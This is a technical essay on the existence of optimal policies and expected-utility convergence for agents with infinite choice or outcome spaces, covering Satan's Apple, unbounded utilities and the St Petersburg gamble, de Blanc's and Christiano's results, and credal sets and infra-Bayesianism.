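Satan's Apple, from the same authors, is harder to repair. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Suppose piece n is worth 2⁻ⁿ and expulsion costs 10. Taking the first n pieces is worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and taking them all is worth −9. Eve's possible choices are infinite sequences of yes and no, which form a compact space, but her utility is not upper semicontinuous at "take everything". Discounting the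 pieces would not help, because the penalty depends on whether she takes infinitely many, which cannot be determined after any finite number of steps.

Continuous utility also ensures that a policy is optimal if no change to a single decision, after any history, would improve it. If some other policy were better, then by continuity, copying it for long enough and then returning to the original would also be better. This combined policy would differ from the original over finitely many steps, so working backwards from the last of them would find a single decision worth changing. This reasoning fails in Satan's Apple. If Eve takes every piece, refusing any one piece only loses her that piece, so no single change is an improvement, even though taking nothing would have been worth 9 more.

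*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* uses the name "discontinuity at infinity" for such cases, where a sequence of choices converges to a limit choice whose utility is much lower than the limit of the utilities in the sequence. The utility function is therefore not upper semicontinuous. The paper compares the agents in these cases to agents with intransitive preferences, because an adversary can pump money out of them even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

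The procrastination paradox, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2013, concerns an agent that wants a button pressed at some time and does not care when. A best policy exists, since pressing at once is worth 1. But suppose the agent reasons at each step that if it waits, its future self will have the same goal and make sure the button gets pressed. Waiting then seems as good as pressing, and the agent never presses. Let v be the value it assigns to waiting. If each estimate depends only on the next step's estimate, then without discounting the only requirement is v = v, which v = 1 satisfies. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the requirement is v = 0.9v, so v = 0 and the agent presses. The undiscounted agent's estimate of the value of waiting is self-consistent but false, and compactness of the policy space does not rule it out.

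### Infinitely many observations do no harm

If the agent has finitely many actions but can observe any natural number, its policies still form a compact space in the product topology, where a sequence of policies converges if the action chosen after each finite history eventually stops changing. The space is not compact under Lattimore and Hutter's distance, which depends on the first step at which two policies can disagree. For example, the policies "pull the left lever only after observing n", one for each n, all first differ from one another at the same step, so they stay a fixed distance apart and no subsequence converges.

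The weaker notion of convergence makes continuity harder to prove, because two nearby policies may disagree after rare observations as early as the second step. For any tolerance ε, there is a step T after which the rewards have total weight at most ε/2. By tightness, finitely many observations have nearly all the probability at each step before T, after each action. Since there are finitely many actions, we can choose a finite set of histories that the agent leaves before step T with probability at most ε/2, whatever policy it follows. Two policies that agree on this set have values within ε, so the value is continuous and a best policy exists.

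For example, suppose an agent observes how many tosses a fair coin takes to land heads, then pulls one of two levers and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The number of tosses exceeds 7 with probability 2⁻⁷, so two policies that pull the same lever after every observation up to 7 differ in value by at most 0.008.

A Bayesian mixture over countably many environments is itself an environment, so the result extends to Bayesian agents. Leike's assumption of finitely many percepts is therefore stronger than necessary for an optimal policy to exist. With finitely many actions, bounded rewards and discounting, existence can even be proved without using compactness of the policy space. The Bellman operator is a contraction, its fixed point gives the optimal value after every history, and an agent that always picks an action with the highest value follows an optimal policy. This also works with uncountably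 many observations if the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking whichever tied action comes first on a list.

Worst-case planning is different, because tightness of each environment in a set does not make the whole set tight.

### Compact action sets and jumps in payoff

Infinite action sets need stronger conditions, and compactness, the relaxation Leike suggests, is not enough by itself. Suppose an agent chooses a number a in [0, 1] and receives a if a < 1 and 0 if a = 1. The action set is compact, but no action attains the supremum of 1. If the agent instead received 0 for every choice below 1 and 1 for choosing 1, the payoff would still jump, but it would be upper semicontinuous and the best action would be 1. A jump in the environment's response can also leave the agent without a best action, for instance if choosing a leads to a good state with probability a when a < 1 and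 never when a = 1.

The theory of Markov decision processes has conditions that rule out both kinds of jump. In such a process, the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. (Any environment fits this form if we take the whole history as the state.) This literature usually minimises costs, so lower semicontinuity does the work that upper semicontinuity does for rewards. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk (2012), in *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*, state the conditions that Manfred Schäl introduced:

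- The cost of a step is lower semicontinuous in the state and action, and bounded below.
- Each state has a compact set of available actions. If states converge to x and the agent picks an available action in each, some subsequence of those actions converges to an action available at x.
- Transitions are weakly continuous: if states and actions converge, the distributions of the next state converge weakly.

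Weak continuity is a mild requirement. Suppose action a moves a robot to position a. The next-state distribution then puts all its probability on a, and it converges weakly as a approaches 1. But the probability of being exactly at position 1 is 0 for every a other than 1, and 1 when a equals 1, so a condition that required the probability of every event to converge would exclude this robot.

Schäl's second condition excludes an agent that can order any quantity or spend any sum. A condition on the cost function can replace the compact action set. Feinberg and Lewis (2018), in *On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes*, call a function inf-compact if, for every number λ, the points where it is at most λ form a compact set. For a cost function, those points are state–action pairs. This condition is too strong when states are unbounded but costs are bounded, because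 one of these sets then contains pairs with every possible state and so cannot be compact. A cost function is K-inf-compact if it becomes inf-compact whenever we restrict the states to a compact set. K-inf-compact costs with weakly continuous transitions include, as special cases, Schäl's conditions and inf-compact costs with weakly continuous transitions.

Under these weaker conditions, with costs bounded below and a discount factor below 1, Feinberg and Lewis report that a best policy exists and can be stationary, meaning that its action depends only on the current state. The argument applies to each state separately. After costs are shifted so that none is negative, an action whose immediate cost exceeds the optimal total cost cannot be optimal. The remaining actions form a compact set, and the immediate cost plus the expected discounted future cost is lower semicontinuous on that set,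 so some action minimises it.

Inventory control is their main application. In a simple case, a shop holds x ≥ 0 units of some liquid and may order any amount a. Each unit ordered costs 1, and the shop pays a penalty of 10 if demand exceeds x + a. Demand is again the number of coin tosses up to the first head, and the shop loses any sales it cannot meet. The action set is not compact. The cost is not inf-compact either, because ordering nothing costs at most 10 however large the stock is. But an order above λ costs more than λ, so when the stock is bounded, the orders with cost at most λ are bounded too, and the cost is K-inf-compact.

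If the shop starts empty and operates for one period, ordering 2, 3 or 4 units has an expected cost of 4.50, 4.25 or about 4.63 respectively, and the best order is 3. The expected cost drops from about 5.50 for orders just below 3 to 4.25 at 3, a jump that lower semicontinuity permits. If the shop also had to pay the penalty when demand exactly equalled its stock, ordering 3 would cost 5.50 and ordering slightly more would cost slightly more than 4.25, so there would be no best order. With many periods and a discount factor of 0.9, never ordering costs at most 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 in total, so no optimal policy orders more than 100 units at once.

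Often the agent does not see the state and has to act on its beliefs about it. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2018), in *Partially Observable Total-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*, treat the belief as the state of a new process and ask when its transitions are weakly continuous. They are if the original transitions are weakly continuous and the observation probabilities are continuous in total variation, meaning that the largest change in the probability of any event tends to 0. Weaker continuity of the observation probabilities is not always enough. If the set of observations is countable, however, weak convergence and convergence in total variation coincide, so weak continuity of the observation probabilities is enough.

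Their theorem also covers undiscounted total cost when no cost is negative. Costs can be unbounded here because the agent avoids large ones, but unbounded rewards attract the agent and raise separate problems.

A best policy is harder to guarantee when policies are judged by their long-run average cost or reward. One exists when there are finitely many states and actions. Feinberg and colleagues cite examples with finitely many states and compact action sets where no best policy exists, and others with infinite state or action sets where no stationary policy is even nearly optimal.

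A three-state process shows how this can happen. In the start state, the agent receives no reward and chooses a number a from 0 to ½. It moves to a good state with probability a, moves to a bad state with probability a², and otherwise stays where it is. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the bad state gives 0 forever. An agent that always chooses the same positive a eventually reaches the good state with probability a/(a + a²) = 1/(1 + a). This probability rises as a shrinks, and a = 0.01 gives a long-run average reward of about 0.99. But an agent that always chooses 0 never leaves the start, and any policy that ever chooses a positive number risks the bad state. No policy attains the supremum of 1, even though the action set is compact and the rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in a. With a discount factor of 0.9, delay reduces the value, and the best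 choice is a = ⅓, with value 0.6.

### What a near-optimal policy gives up

When no best policy exists, an agent that settles for a policy within some tolerance ε of the supremum knows that another available policy is better.

A policy can also be ε-optimal at the first step without being so later, as Leike notes. With γ = 0.9, a policy that earns the maximum reward for 44 steps and nothing afterwards loses less than 1% of the possible value, but after those 44 steps it is as bad as a policy can be. Similarly, a policy can respond disastrously to an unlikely observation, such as one with probability 0.5%, and still be within 1% of the best.

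His definition of an ε-optimal policy therefore requires a shortfall below ε after every history. When rewards are bounded and discounted, such a policy exists even with infinitely many actions. If each action falls short of the best available value by at most δ, the total shortfall after any history is at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this bound is 10δ, so an agent must choose each action to within 0.1% to stay within 1% overall.

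Replanning can cause a similar loss. Suppose the agent makes an ε-optimal plan, takes its first action, discards the rest and plans again. Each action falls short by at most ε, so the total shortfall is at most ε/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.9, for example, plans within 1% of optimal lead to a total shortfall of at most 10%. Without discounting there is no such bound. In the collection problem, "wait 100 more steps, then collect" is always within 0.01 of the supremum, but an agent that adopts this plan again at every step never collects. If it had kept to its first plan, it would have received more than 0.99.

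This is why Arntzenius and colleagues emphasize binding, the ability to commit to a whole sequence of choices at once. They hold that an agent who chooses rationally at each step has met every requirement of decision theory, even if the sequence ends in disaster. On their view, Donald, the agent in their Purgatory example, needs a way to bind himself rather than a new decision rule. This defence of standard decision theory relies on the principle that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

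Whichever side is right about blame, binding makes a near-optimal plan safe to follow but does not create a best plan. An agent that can commit to collecting at step 99 secures 0.99 and avoids waiting forever, but committing to step 100 would have been better still. Getting a best plan requires changing the utility function or the set of choices.

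## Does tightness suffice when utility is unbounded?

When utility is unbounded, tightness does not ensure that expected utilities converge to the expected utility of the limit. Sagitov's distributions, which give 0 with probability 1 − 1/n and n² with probability 1/n, are tight and converge weakly to the distribution that gives 0 with certainty. But if utility equals the number received, the nth distribution has expected utility n, while the limit has expected utility 0. The expected utilities grow because the prize grows faster than its probability shrinks.

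An agent can have no best choice for this reason even if expected utilities stay bounded. Suppose its utility equals its winnings and it picks a number a in [0, 1]. If a is positive, it wins 1/a with probability a(1 − a) and otherwise nothing. If a = 0, it wins nothing. For example, a = 0.01 gives a 0.99% chance of winning 100, so the expected utility is 0.99. The action set is compact, the distributions of winnings are tight, and they vary weakly continuously with a. Yet expected utility is 1 − a for every positive a and 0 at a = 0, so no choice attains the supremum of 1.

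Unbounded costs cause less trouble. The expectation of a nonnegative continuous function can drop at a weak limit but can't jump up, so it has the lower semicontinuity that a cost-minimising agent needs.

### Uniform integrability

The missing condition is uniform integrability. A utility function U is uniformly integrable over a family of distributions if, for every ε > 0, there is a single bound c such that, under every distribution in the family, outcomes with |U| > c contribute at most ε to the expectation of |U|. In the first example, this contribution equals n whenever n² > c, so no bound works.

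If distributions Pₙ converge weakly to P, and U is continuous and uniformly integrable over the Pₙ, then the expectation of U under Pₙ converges to its expectation under P. Given ε > 0, take c from the definition of uniform integrability, and let V be U cut off at c and −c. V is bounded and continuous, so its expectation under Pₙ converges to its expectation under P. The cut-off changes U only where |U| > c, and by at most |U|, so the expectation of |U − V| under each Pₙ is at most ε. The same bound holds under P. For any m > 0, the smaller of |U − V| and m is bounded and continuous, so its expectation under P is a limit of numbers no greater than ε, and letting m grow shows that the expectation of |U − V| under P is at most ε. The expectations of U under Pₙ and P therefore differ by at most 2ε plus a term that tends to 0, and ε was arbitrary.

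For nonnegative utilities, uniform integrability over the sequence is also necessary for finite expectations to converge to the finite expectation under the weak limit. A bounded mean does not guarantee it, since it fails in the 1/a game even though the means never exceed 1. A bounded second moment is sufficient because |U| is less than U²/c wherever |U| > c. If the expectation of U² is at most C throughout the sequence, these outcomes contribute at most C/c to the expectation of |U|. With C = 100, utilities above 10,000 contribute at most 0.01.

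### The St Petersburg gamble

Even a single distribution can fail the condition, as the St Petersburg gamble does. The gamble derives from a dice problem that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. In the standard version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ if this takes n tosses. If the prizes are in units of utility, each possible n contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expectation, so the expectation is infinite. The distribution is still tight, as every single distribution on the natural numbers is, and the prize is at most 128 with probability over 99%. But the prizes above any bound c contribute an infinite amount to the expectation. If the game instead ends without a prize after m tails, its expected utility is m, and these truncated games converge weakly to the full one as m grows.

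In an early response to the paradox, Cramér suggested in 1728 that the value of money might grow as the square root of the amount, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. A version with prizes of 1, 2, 4, … coins is then worth about 2.9 coins for certain. But if utility has no upper bound, larger prizes can offset any such diminishing returns, so modern versions state the prizes in utility.

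Adding 1 to every prize improves the gamble but leaves its expectation infinite, so calling its value infinite doesn't settle how it compares with other things. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) argues that no certain outcome could be exactly as good as the gamble, even on a scale with infinite values. The gamble is better than each truncated game, so it is better than any finite prize. But it always pays a finite amount, so anything worth more than every finite prize is better than the gamble.

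An agent can't avoid the problem by doubting that anyone would honour the bet, because any positive probability of playing the game makes the expectation infinite.

### De Blanc's theorems

Agents such as AIXI give positive probability to every computable environment, and some of these environments offer enormous payoffs. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves that this makes expected utility diverge. In his setting, the environment is an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent knows the function's values at finitely many inputs and is considering a new input k. Its utility depends on the output. He makes two assumptions:

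- The prior gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the data. These probabilities have a positive lower bound that is computable from the function's place in a list of all programs, though the prior itself need not be computable.
- The absolute value of utility is at least as large as some unbounded computable function of the output.

The sum defining the expected utility of k then does not converge. So a computable utility function has convergent expectations under such a prior if and only if it is bounded.

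For example, a program can search for an output whose utility is at least 2ᵐ in absolute value, and return it on input k. Specifying m takes about 2 log₂ m bits. If each extra bit halves a program's prior weight, this program has probability at least some constant times 1/m². The magnitude of its term in the expected-utility sum is at least a constant times 2ᵐ/m², which grows without bound as m increases.

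The full proof covers any computable lower bound on the prior, however quickly it falls. Let B(j) be the largest output on input k among the first j programs, ignoring those that never halt. Like the Busy Beaver numbers, B(j) exceeds any given computable function of j infinitely often. De Blanc takes the program that outputs B(j) and turns it into a hypothesis that fits all the data and gives a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value on input k. The reciprocal of this hypothesis's probability is at most a computable function of j, and B(j) exceeds that function infinitely often. Each time, the hypothesis contributes a term of absolute value at least 1 to the expected utility series, and a series with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

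*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on its infinite sequence of perceptions. If a computation can confirm, from finite beginnings of such sequences, that utility exceeds any chosen bound, then every policy's expected utility is either +∞ or undefined. If a computation can also confirm that utility falls below any chosen bound, every policy's expected utility is undefined. More evidence doesn't help as long as utility remains unbounded over the futures that are still possible, because some hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen and predict vast utilities later.

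Finite alphabets make the space of histories compact, so every continuous utility function on it is bounded. This covers the continuous utility functions of Wyeth and Hutter. It also covers the functions de Blanc calls computable, which are continuous because finite beginnings of a history give upper and lower bounds that converge to its utility. But the 2009 theorem requires only the lower bounds. Suppose each perception is 0 or 1, and utility is n if the first 1 arrives at step n and 0 if none ever arrives. This utility is unbounded although the space of histories is compact, and the theorem applies until the first 1 arrives.

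De Blanc suggests four ways out: a bounded utility function, a smaller class of hypotheses, an uncomputable utility function, or a utility function that depends on something other than perceptions. The last option may not help much. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* argues that expected utility also diverges for a total utilitarian who cares about the universe itself. A program can have all past observations built in and then generate a universe whose value grows rapidly with a number m, while the program's prior probability falls only like 1/m.

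### Christiano's impossibility results

Paul Christiano (2022), in *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, proves that when utility is unbounded, any ranking of gambles must violate at least one of three conditions, even if it uses a rule other than expected utility. He assumes only a preference relation over probability distributions on outcomes, and this relation need not be complete or transitive.

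- Antisymmetry: it is never the case that A is better than B and B is better than A.
- Unbounded utilities: there are outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, X₄, … such that each is worse than a fair coin toss between X₀ and the next outcome in the list.
- Dominance: if each gamble in one list is worse than its counterpart in another, then mixing the first list gives a worse gamble than mixing the second with the same probabilities. The lists may be infinite.

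Let L be the gamble ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + (1/16)X₃ + …, where the fractions are probabilities. Suppose we replace each outcome with a fair coin toss between X₀ and the next outcome. Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new gamble is better than L. In the new gamble, X₀ has probability ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½, X₁ has probability ½ × ½ = ¼, X₂ has probability ½ × ¼ = ⅛, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in L, so L is better than itself, which contradicts the irreflexivity of strict preference.

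If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, even a weaker dominance condition leads to a contradiction. The condition is that if every gamble in a mixture is better than some outcome, the mixture is too, and likewise for worse. Suppose a gamble yields utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27, … with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, …, and compare it with a certain 0. The first four terms of its expectation are 0.5, −0.75, 1.125 and −1.6875. If we pair the first term with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every pair has a negative total, so the gamble is a mixture of gambles worse than 0 and must itself be worse than 0. If we instead leave the first term alone and pair the rest in order, every part is positive, so the gamble must be better than 0.

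### Which condition to drop

Christiano thinks rejecting unbounded utilities is the easiest way out, but notes that it may not be open to everyone, because whether someone's utility is bounded depends on what they want. Ignoring small probabilities would violate dominance even for finite mixtures. Treating all infinitely good gambles as incomparable would mean that adding a dollar to every outcome of such a gamble is no improvement. He suggests that a committed defender of unbounded utility should stop representing uncertainty with probabilities, though he later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance.

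Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, defends that last option. He rejects dominance reasoning over infinitely many cases but keeps it for finitely many. He also keeps the assumption that all gambles can be ranked, as well as stochastic dominance, the principle that shifting probability from worse outcomes to better ones is an improvement. He proves that these principles are consistent with unbounded utility. But they do not imply that a gamble with infinitely many outcomes is worth its expected utility, even when that expectation is finite.

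Goodsell uses two St Petersburg gambles on one sequence of coin tosses to show what the theory gives up. The first gamble starts with the first toss, and the second starts with the second toss. Both have the same distribution of prizes, so he counts them as equally good. But if the second gamble pays 2ⁿ, the first pays 2 or 2ⁿ⁺¹ with equal probability, for an average of 2ⁿ + 1. The first gamble therefore looks better by 1 whatever the second pays. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, instead keep a form of coherence under which an agent can't always be indifferent between gambles with the same distribution.

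Giving up infinite dominance can also cost an agent money. Russell and Isaacs describe Lin, who values money linearly and holds a St Petersburg ticket. By making a trip that costs $50, she can exchange it for $100 plus a ticket to an independent St Petersburg gamble. The exchange looks worthwhile, so she goes. On arrival she learns that the other ticket pays only $16. Her own is still worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and has wasted $50. She would have kept it whatever finite sum the other ticket paid. One can reply, as Arntzenius and colleagues do in similar cases, that each choice was rational and Lin merely had no way to commit to the exchange in advance. Russell and Isaacs answer that this would equally undermine the standard argument for dominance over finitely many cases. Their point has force against Goodsell, who wants to keep the finite principle.

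### Repairs and their costs

A bounded utility function is uniformly integrable over every family of distributions, so weak convergence is enough again. But boundedness has a drawback when large numbers of lives are at stake, which Goodsell illustrates with an argument adapted from Vann McGee. Suppose utility rises with the number of happy lives but is already close to its upper limit at n lives. A fair coin toss decides whether the world contains one person or 100n people. The agent can either give an extra chocolate bar to the one person in the first case, or ensure that all 100n people survive, instead of only n, in the second. If n is large enough, the agent must choose the chocolate, because the other 99n lives add almost no utility.

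Russell and Isaacs accept infinite dominance but require a condition weaker than bounded utility, which rules out any infinite sequence of prospects each at least twice as good as the last, relative to a fixed baseline. The condition still allows someone to prefer any chance of visiting the aquarium, however small, to a certain visit to the park. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) represents such preferences with sequences of bounded numbers, compared at the first entry where they differ.

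A second repair lets rewards grow but limits their growth with a weighting function. Choose a function w of the state that is at least 1 everywhere, and suppose the reward in state x is never larger than w(x) in absolute value. The weighted norm of a value function V is the smallest M such that |V(x)| ≤ M × w(x) in every state. Suppose also that, whatever the agent does, the expected value of w after one step is at most βw(x), with γβ < 1. The total discounted reward from x is then at most

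w(x)(1 + γβ + (γβ)² + …) = w(x)/(1 − γβ).

The Bellman operator is a contraction in the weighted norm, with factor γβ instead of γ. If w is 1 plus the agent's wealth, γ = 0.9, and w can grow by at most 5% per step on average, then γβ = 0.945 and the total is at most about 18w(x). If the agent could double w at every step, γβ would be 1.8 and the bound would fail.

This makes values finite, but a best action may still not exist. If action sets are compact and rewards and transitions are continuous, a best action exists when the expected next value of w is also continuous in the action. This continuity makes w uniformly integrable along any convergent sequence of actions. The 1/a game fails this condition with w equal to 1 plus the winnings, because the expected value of w drops from nearly 2 to 1 at a = 0. The method also requires a growth bound that holds for every action, but for any such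 bound, a universal prior gives some probability to environments that break it.

The remaining repair is to restrict which gambles are allowed. Wakker's (1993) *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* uses a truncation-continuity condition to extend Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility to unbounded utilities. The extension covers normal distributions and others with a finite first moment. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one commenter pointed out that a class of such gambles can be closed under finite mixtures and under conditioning on events of positive probability. Christiano's proof needs infinite mixtures, so it does not apply to such a class.

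An agent's own beliefs, however, may fall outside the class. Christiano replied that, under his actual uncertainty, the expected value of quantities such as the number of happy people already seems to diverge, as in the St Petersburg gamble. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the gamble because no bank could cover the prizes, but Goodsell points out that the expectation diverges even without guaranteed payment, if the probability of payment falls slowly enough as the prize grows. An agent could adopt a prior that makes high-stakes hypotheses improbable enough for expectations to converge. But by de Blanc's first theorem, if the agent's utility is computable and unbounded, such a prior over all computable environments can't have a positive computable lower bound.

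Even when every available gamble has a finite expected utility, there may be no best one. For example, each truncated St Petersburg game has a finite expected utility, but an agent that can choose any of them can always increase its expected utility by choosing a game that allows one more toss.

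## Which sets of probabilities can an ambiguity-averse agent hold over an infinite space?

With infinitely many outcomes, a credal set may contain no worst case for some bets, such as one that pays 1/n on outcome n. Some cautious ways of valuing bets also don't correspond to any set of countably additive distributions. Both problems arise even when utilities are bounded.

### Two descriptions of worst-case evaluation

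Write ψ(f) for the agent's value for a bet that pays f(x) in outcome x. One way to describe the agent is by a credal set C, with

ψ(f) = inf {E_P[f] : P in C},

where inf is the greatest lower bound. It is a minimum if some P in C attains it. Take the urn of 100 balls of which at most 25 are red. A bet that pays 1 on red has value 0, and a bet that pays 1 on black has value 0.75. Half of each bet together pay ½ whatever the colour, which is more than the average of the two values, 0.375. Because hedging never hurts, ψ is concave, meaning that a mixture of two bets is worth at least the same mixture of their values. It is also monotone, since raising a payoff never lowers the value.

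The other description starts from ψ. If ψ is concave and monotone, and ψ(af + c) = aψ(f) + c for every a ≥ 0 and every constant c, we can recover a credal set by taking every P with E_P[f] ≥ ψ(f) for all f. In the urn, the values 0 and 0.75 mean that red must have probability at least 0 and black at least 0.75, so the chance of red lies between 0 and ¼, as it should. This correspondence between sets and functionals is called duality.

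To prove it, we need to find, for each f, a distribution under which the expectation of f is ψ(f). The Hahn–Banach theorem supplies a linear functional ℓ that equals ψ at f and is at least ψ everywhere else. For a nonnegative bet g, ℓ(g) ≥ ψ(g) ≥ 0. Also ℓ(1) ≥ 1 and ℓ(−1) ≥ −1, so ℓ(1) = 1. With finitely many outcomes, ℓ is therefore the expectation under some probability distribution. With infinitely many, ℓ still gives every event a probability, but linearity guarantees only that these probabilities are finitely additive.

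### Gilboa and Schmeidler's priors

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) derives the worst-case rule from preferences. The agent ranks acts, which assign a lottery over prizes to each state of the world. Ordinary expected utility theory requires that mixing two acts with a third never changes their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act is constant, because a constant act can't hedge against anything. They also require that a mixture of two equally good acts be at least as good as either. An agent satisfies these axioms, along with standard conditions such as transitivity, exactly when it maximises its lowest expected utility over a closed convex set of finitely additive distributions, and its preferences determine that set uniquely.

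The set of all finitely additive probability distributions over a space is always compact in the weak* topology, in which distributions converge when the probability of every event converges. Each distribution assigns every event a number in [0, 1], so it is a point in a product of copies of [0, 1], one per event, and this product is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. The rules that the total probability is 1 and that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) for disjoint A and B each involve finitely many events, so the points that satisfy each rule form a closed set. The points that satisfy all the rules therefore form a closed subset of a compact space, which is itself compact. Countable additivity constrains infinitely many events at once, and the distributions that satisfy it don't form a closed set.

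Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent therefore has a worst case for every bounded bet, however little it knows. If it knows nothing about a natural number n, its worst cases for a bet that pays 1/n are the finitely additive distributions that give every finite set probability 0. The drawback is that the agent values this bet at 0, even though it always pays a positive amount.

### Monotone continuity

Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and colleagues (2005), in *Monotone Continuous Multiple Priors*, identify monotone continuity as the extra axiom that excludes these distributions. Suppose the agent prefers act f to act g, and E₁, E₂, … are shrinking events with no outcome common to all of them. The axiom requires that if we replace the payoff of either act on Eₙ with a fixed prize, the agent still prefers f to g once n is large enough.

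To see how this constrains the priors, let f pay 1 for certain and g pay 0.99 for certain. Suppose we change f to pay 0 on Eₙ. Its value becomes 1 minus the highest probability that any prior gives Eₙ. For the agent still to prefer f to g, every prior must give Eₙ probability below 0.01, with the same n for all of them. The same argument works for any tolerance, so every prior is countably additive. On the natural numbers, we can take Eₙ to be the numbers above n, and the condition then means that the credal set is tight.

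The converse uses the fact that Gilboa and Schmeidler's set of priors is automatically compact. If every prior in the set is countably additive, the probability of Eₙ decreases to 0 under each one. For each n, that probability varies continuously with the prior. By Dini's theorem, continuous functions that decrease to 0 at every point of a compact set do so at a common rate.

The resulting set of priors is "weakly compact" in a stronger sense than compactness under weak convergence, because the agent can bet on every event. For example, the set of all distributions on the points 0, 1, ½, ⅓, … is compact under weak convergence but not in this stronger sense. Let Eₙ consist of 1/n and all smaller positive points. These events shrink to the empty set, yet for every n some prior gives Eₙ probability 1, so monotone continuity fails. An agent that evaluates only continuous payoffs can still hold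 this set of priors, because a bet on Eₙ is discontinuous at 0 and the agent never evaluates it. On the natural numbers every payoff is continuous, so the two kinds of compactness agree.

### Why updating leads out of compact spaces

Vanessa Kosoy and a researcher writing as Diffractor developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory that uses continuous payoffs. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* notes that few results cover reinforcement learners whose hypotheses exclude the true environment. A community overview, *Infra-Bayesianism*, describes the theory as an answer to this problem and says it builds on imprecise probability, the existing study of credal sets.

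The theory generalises credal sets so that an agent can update without abandoning plans it made earlier. Suppose the agent observes an event E, and it would have received utility 1 if E hadn't occurred. One prior gives E probability 0.5 and another gives it 0.8. Before the observation, a plan that yields utility 0.5 whenever E occurs had expected utility 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 under the first prior and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 under the second, so the second is the worst case. Ordinary conditioning on E loses this difference between the priors, because the plan has expected utility 0.5 under both conditional distributions.

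The theory therefore keeps, for each prior, a pair (m, b) called an a-measure, where m is the prior restricted to E, without rescaling its total to 1, and b is the expected utility from the cases where E fails. The value ψ(f) of a payoff f is the infimum of m(f) + b over the set of pairs, where m(f) is the integral of f against m. The functional ψ is called an inframeasure. It is concave and monotone, it satisfies ψ(0) ≥ 0, and it is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that ψ(f) and ψ(g) differ by at most the supremum of |f − g|. A credal set is the special case in which every m has total 1 and every b is 0.

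*Basic Inframeasure Theory* (August 2020) assumed a compact metric space of outcomes, but updating can produce a space that isn't compact. Evidence can be a continuous likelihood function L, which leaves the agent uncertain only about outcomes where L is positive. If L(x) = x on [0, 1], those outcomes form the non-compact interval (0, 1]. The first version of the theory added the endpoint 0 back. This excludes the payoff sin(1/x), which is continuous on (0, 1] but has no continuous extension to 0, even though the quantity that enters the update, x·sin(1/x), does extend. Payoffs like sin(1/x) arise because conditional expectations can vary wildly as the likelihood approaches 0.

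*Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* (December 2020) therefore moved to Polish spaces, whose open subsets are also Polish. For example, (0, 1] is complete under a new metric, which is the difference between 1/L(x) and 1/L(y) plus a rescaled version of the old distance. The points 0.1 and 0.01 are then about 91 apart, and 0 is infinitely far away.

In place of compactness, the 2020 theory required compact almost-support, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a compact set K such that if two payoffs agree on K, their values differ by at most ε times the largest difference between the payoffs. This condition holds after the update in the example. If f and f′ agree on [ε, 1], then x·f(x) and x·f′(x) differ by at most ε times the largest difference between f and f′. By the 1-Lipschitz property, the values before rescaling satisfy the same bound, so we can take K = [ε, 1]. Rescaling by a fixed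 positive factor only changes which ε we need.

### The limit inferior and the infimum

*Infra-Topology* (Diffractor, 22 April 2022) describes a gap in the proof of duality that the move to Polish spaces exposed. Two functionals on the natural numbers show what can go wrong.

The limit inferior of f is the largest number c such that, for every ε > 0, f(n) eventually stays above c − ε. An agent that values f by its limit inferior ignores any finite set of outcomes. The limit inferior has all four basic properties, so if the duality held here, it would be the infimum of m(f) + b over a set of a-measures (m, b). Let fₖ pay 1 if n > k and 0 otherwise. Each fₖ has limit inferior 1, so every a-measure in the set would satisfy m(fₖ) + b ≥ 1 for every k. By countable additivity, m(fₖ) falls to 0 as k grows, so every b would be at least 1. The zero payoff would then have value at least 1, but its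 limit inferior is 0.

This difficulty does not arise if the distributions need only be finitely additive. The limit inferior is the minimum expected value over all such distributions that give every finite set probability 0, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow this agent, though adding monotone continuity rules it out.

The second functional is the infimum of f, which describes an agent that knows only that n is a natural number. This functional does come from countably additive distributions, since it is the infimum of the expected payoff over all of them. No distribution need attain it. For example, the bet that pays 1/n has infimum 0 but a positive expected payoff under every countably additive distribution. However, the infimum lacks compact almost-support. Let gₖ pay 1 if n ≤ k and 0 otherwise. A compact set of natural numbers is finite, so for large enough k, gₖ agrees with the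 constant payoff 1 on the whole set. But the infimum of gₖ is 0, while that of the constant is 1.

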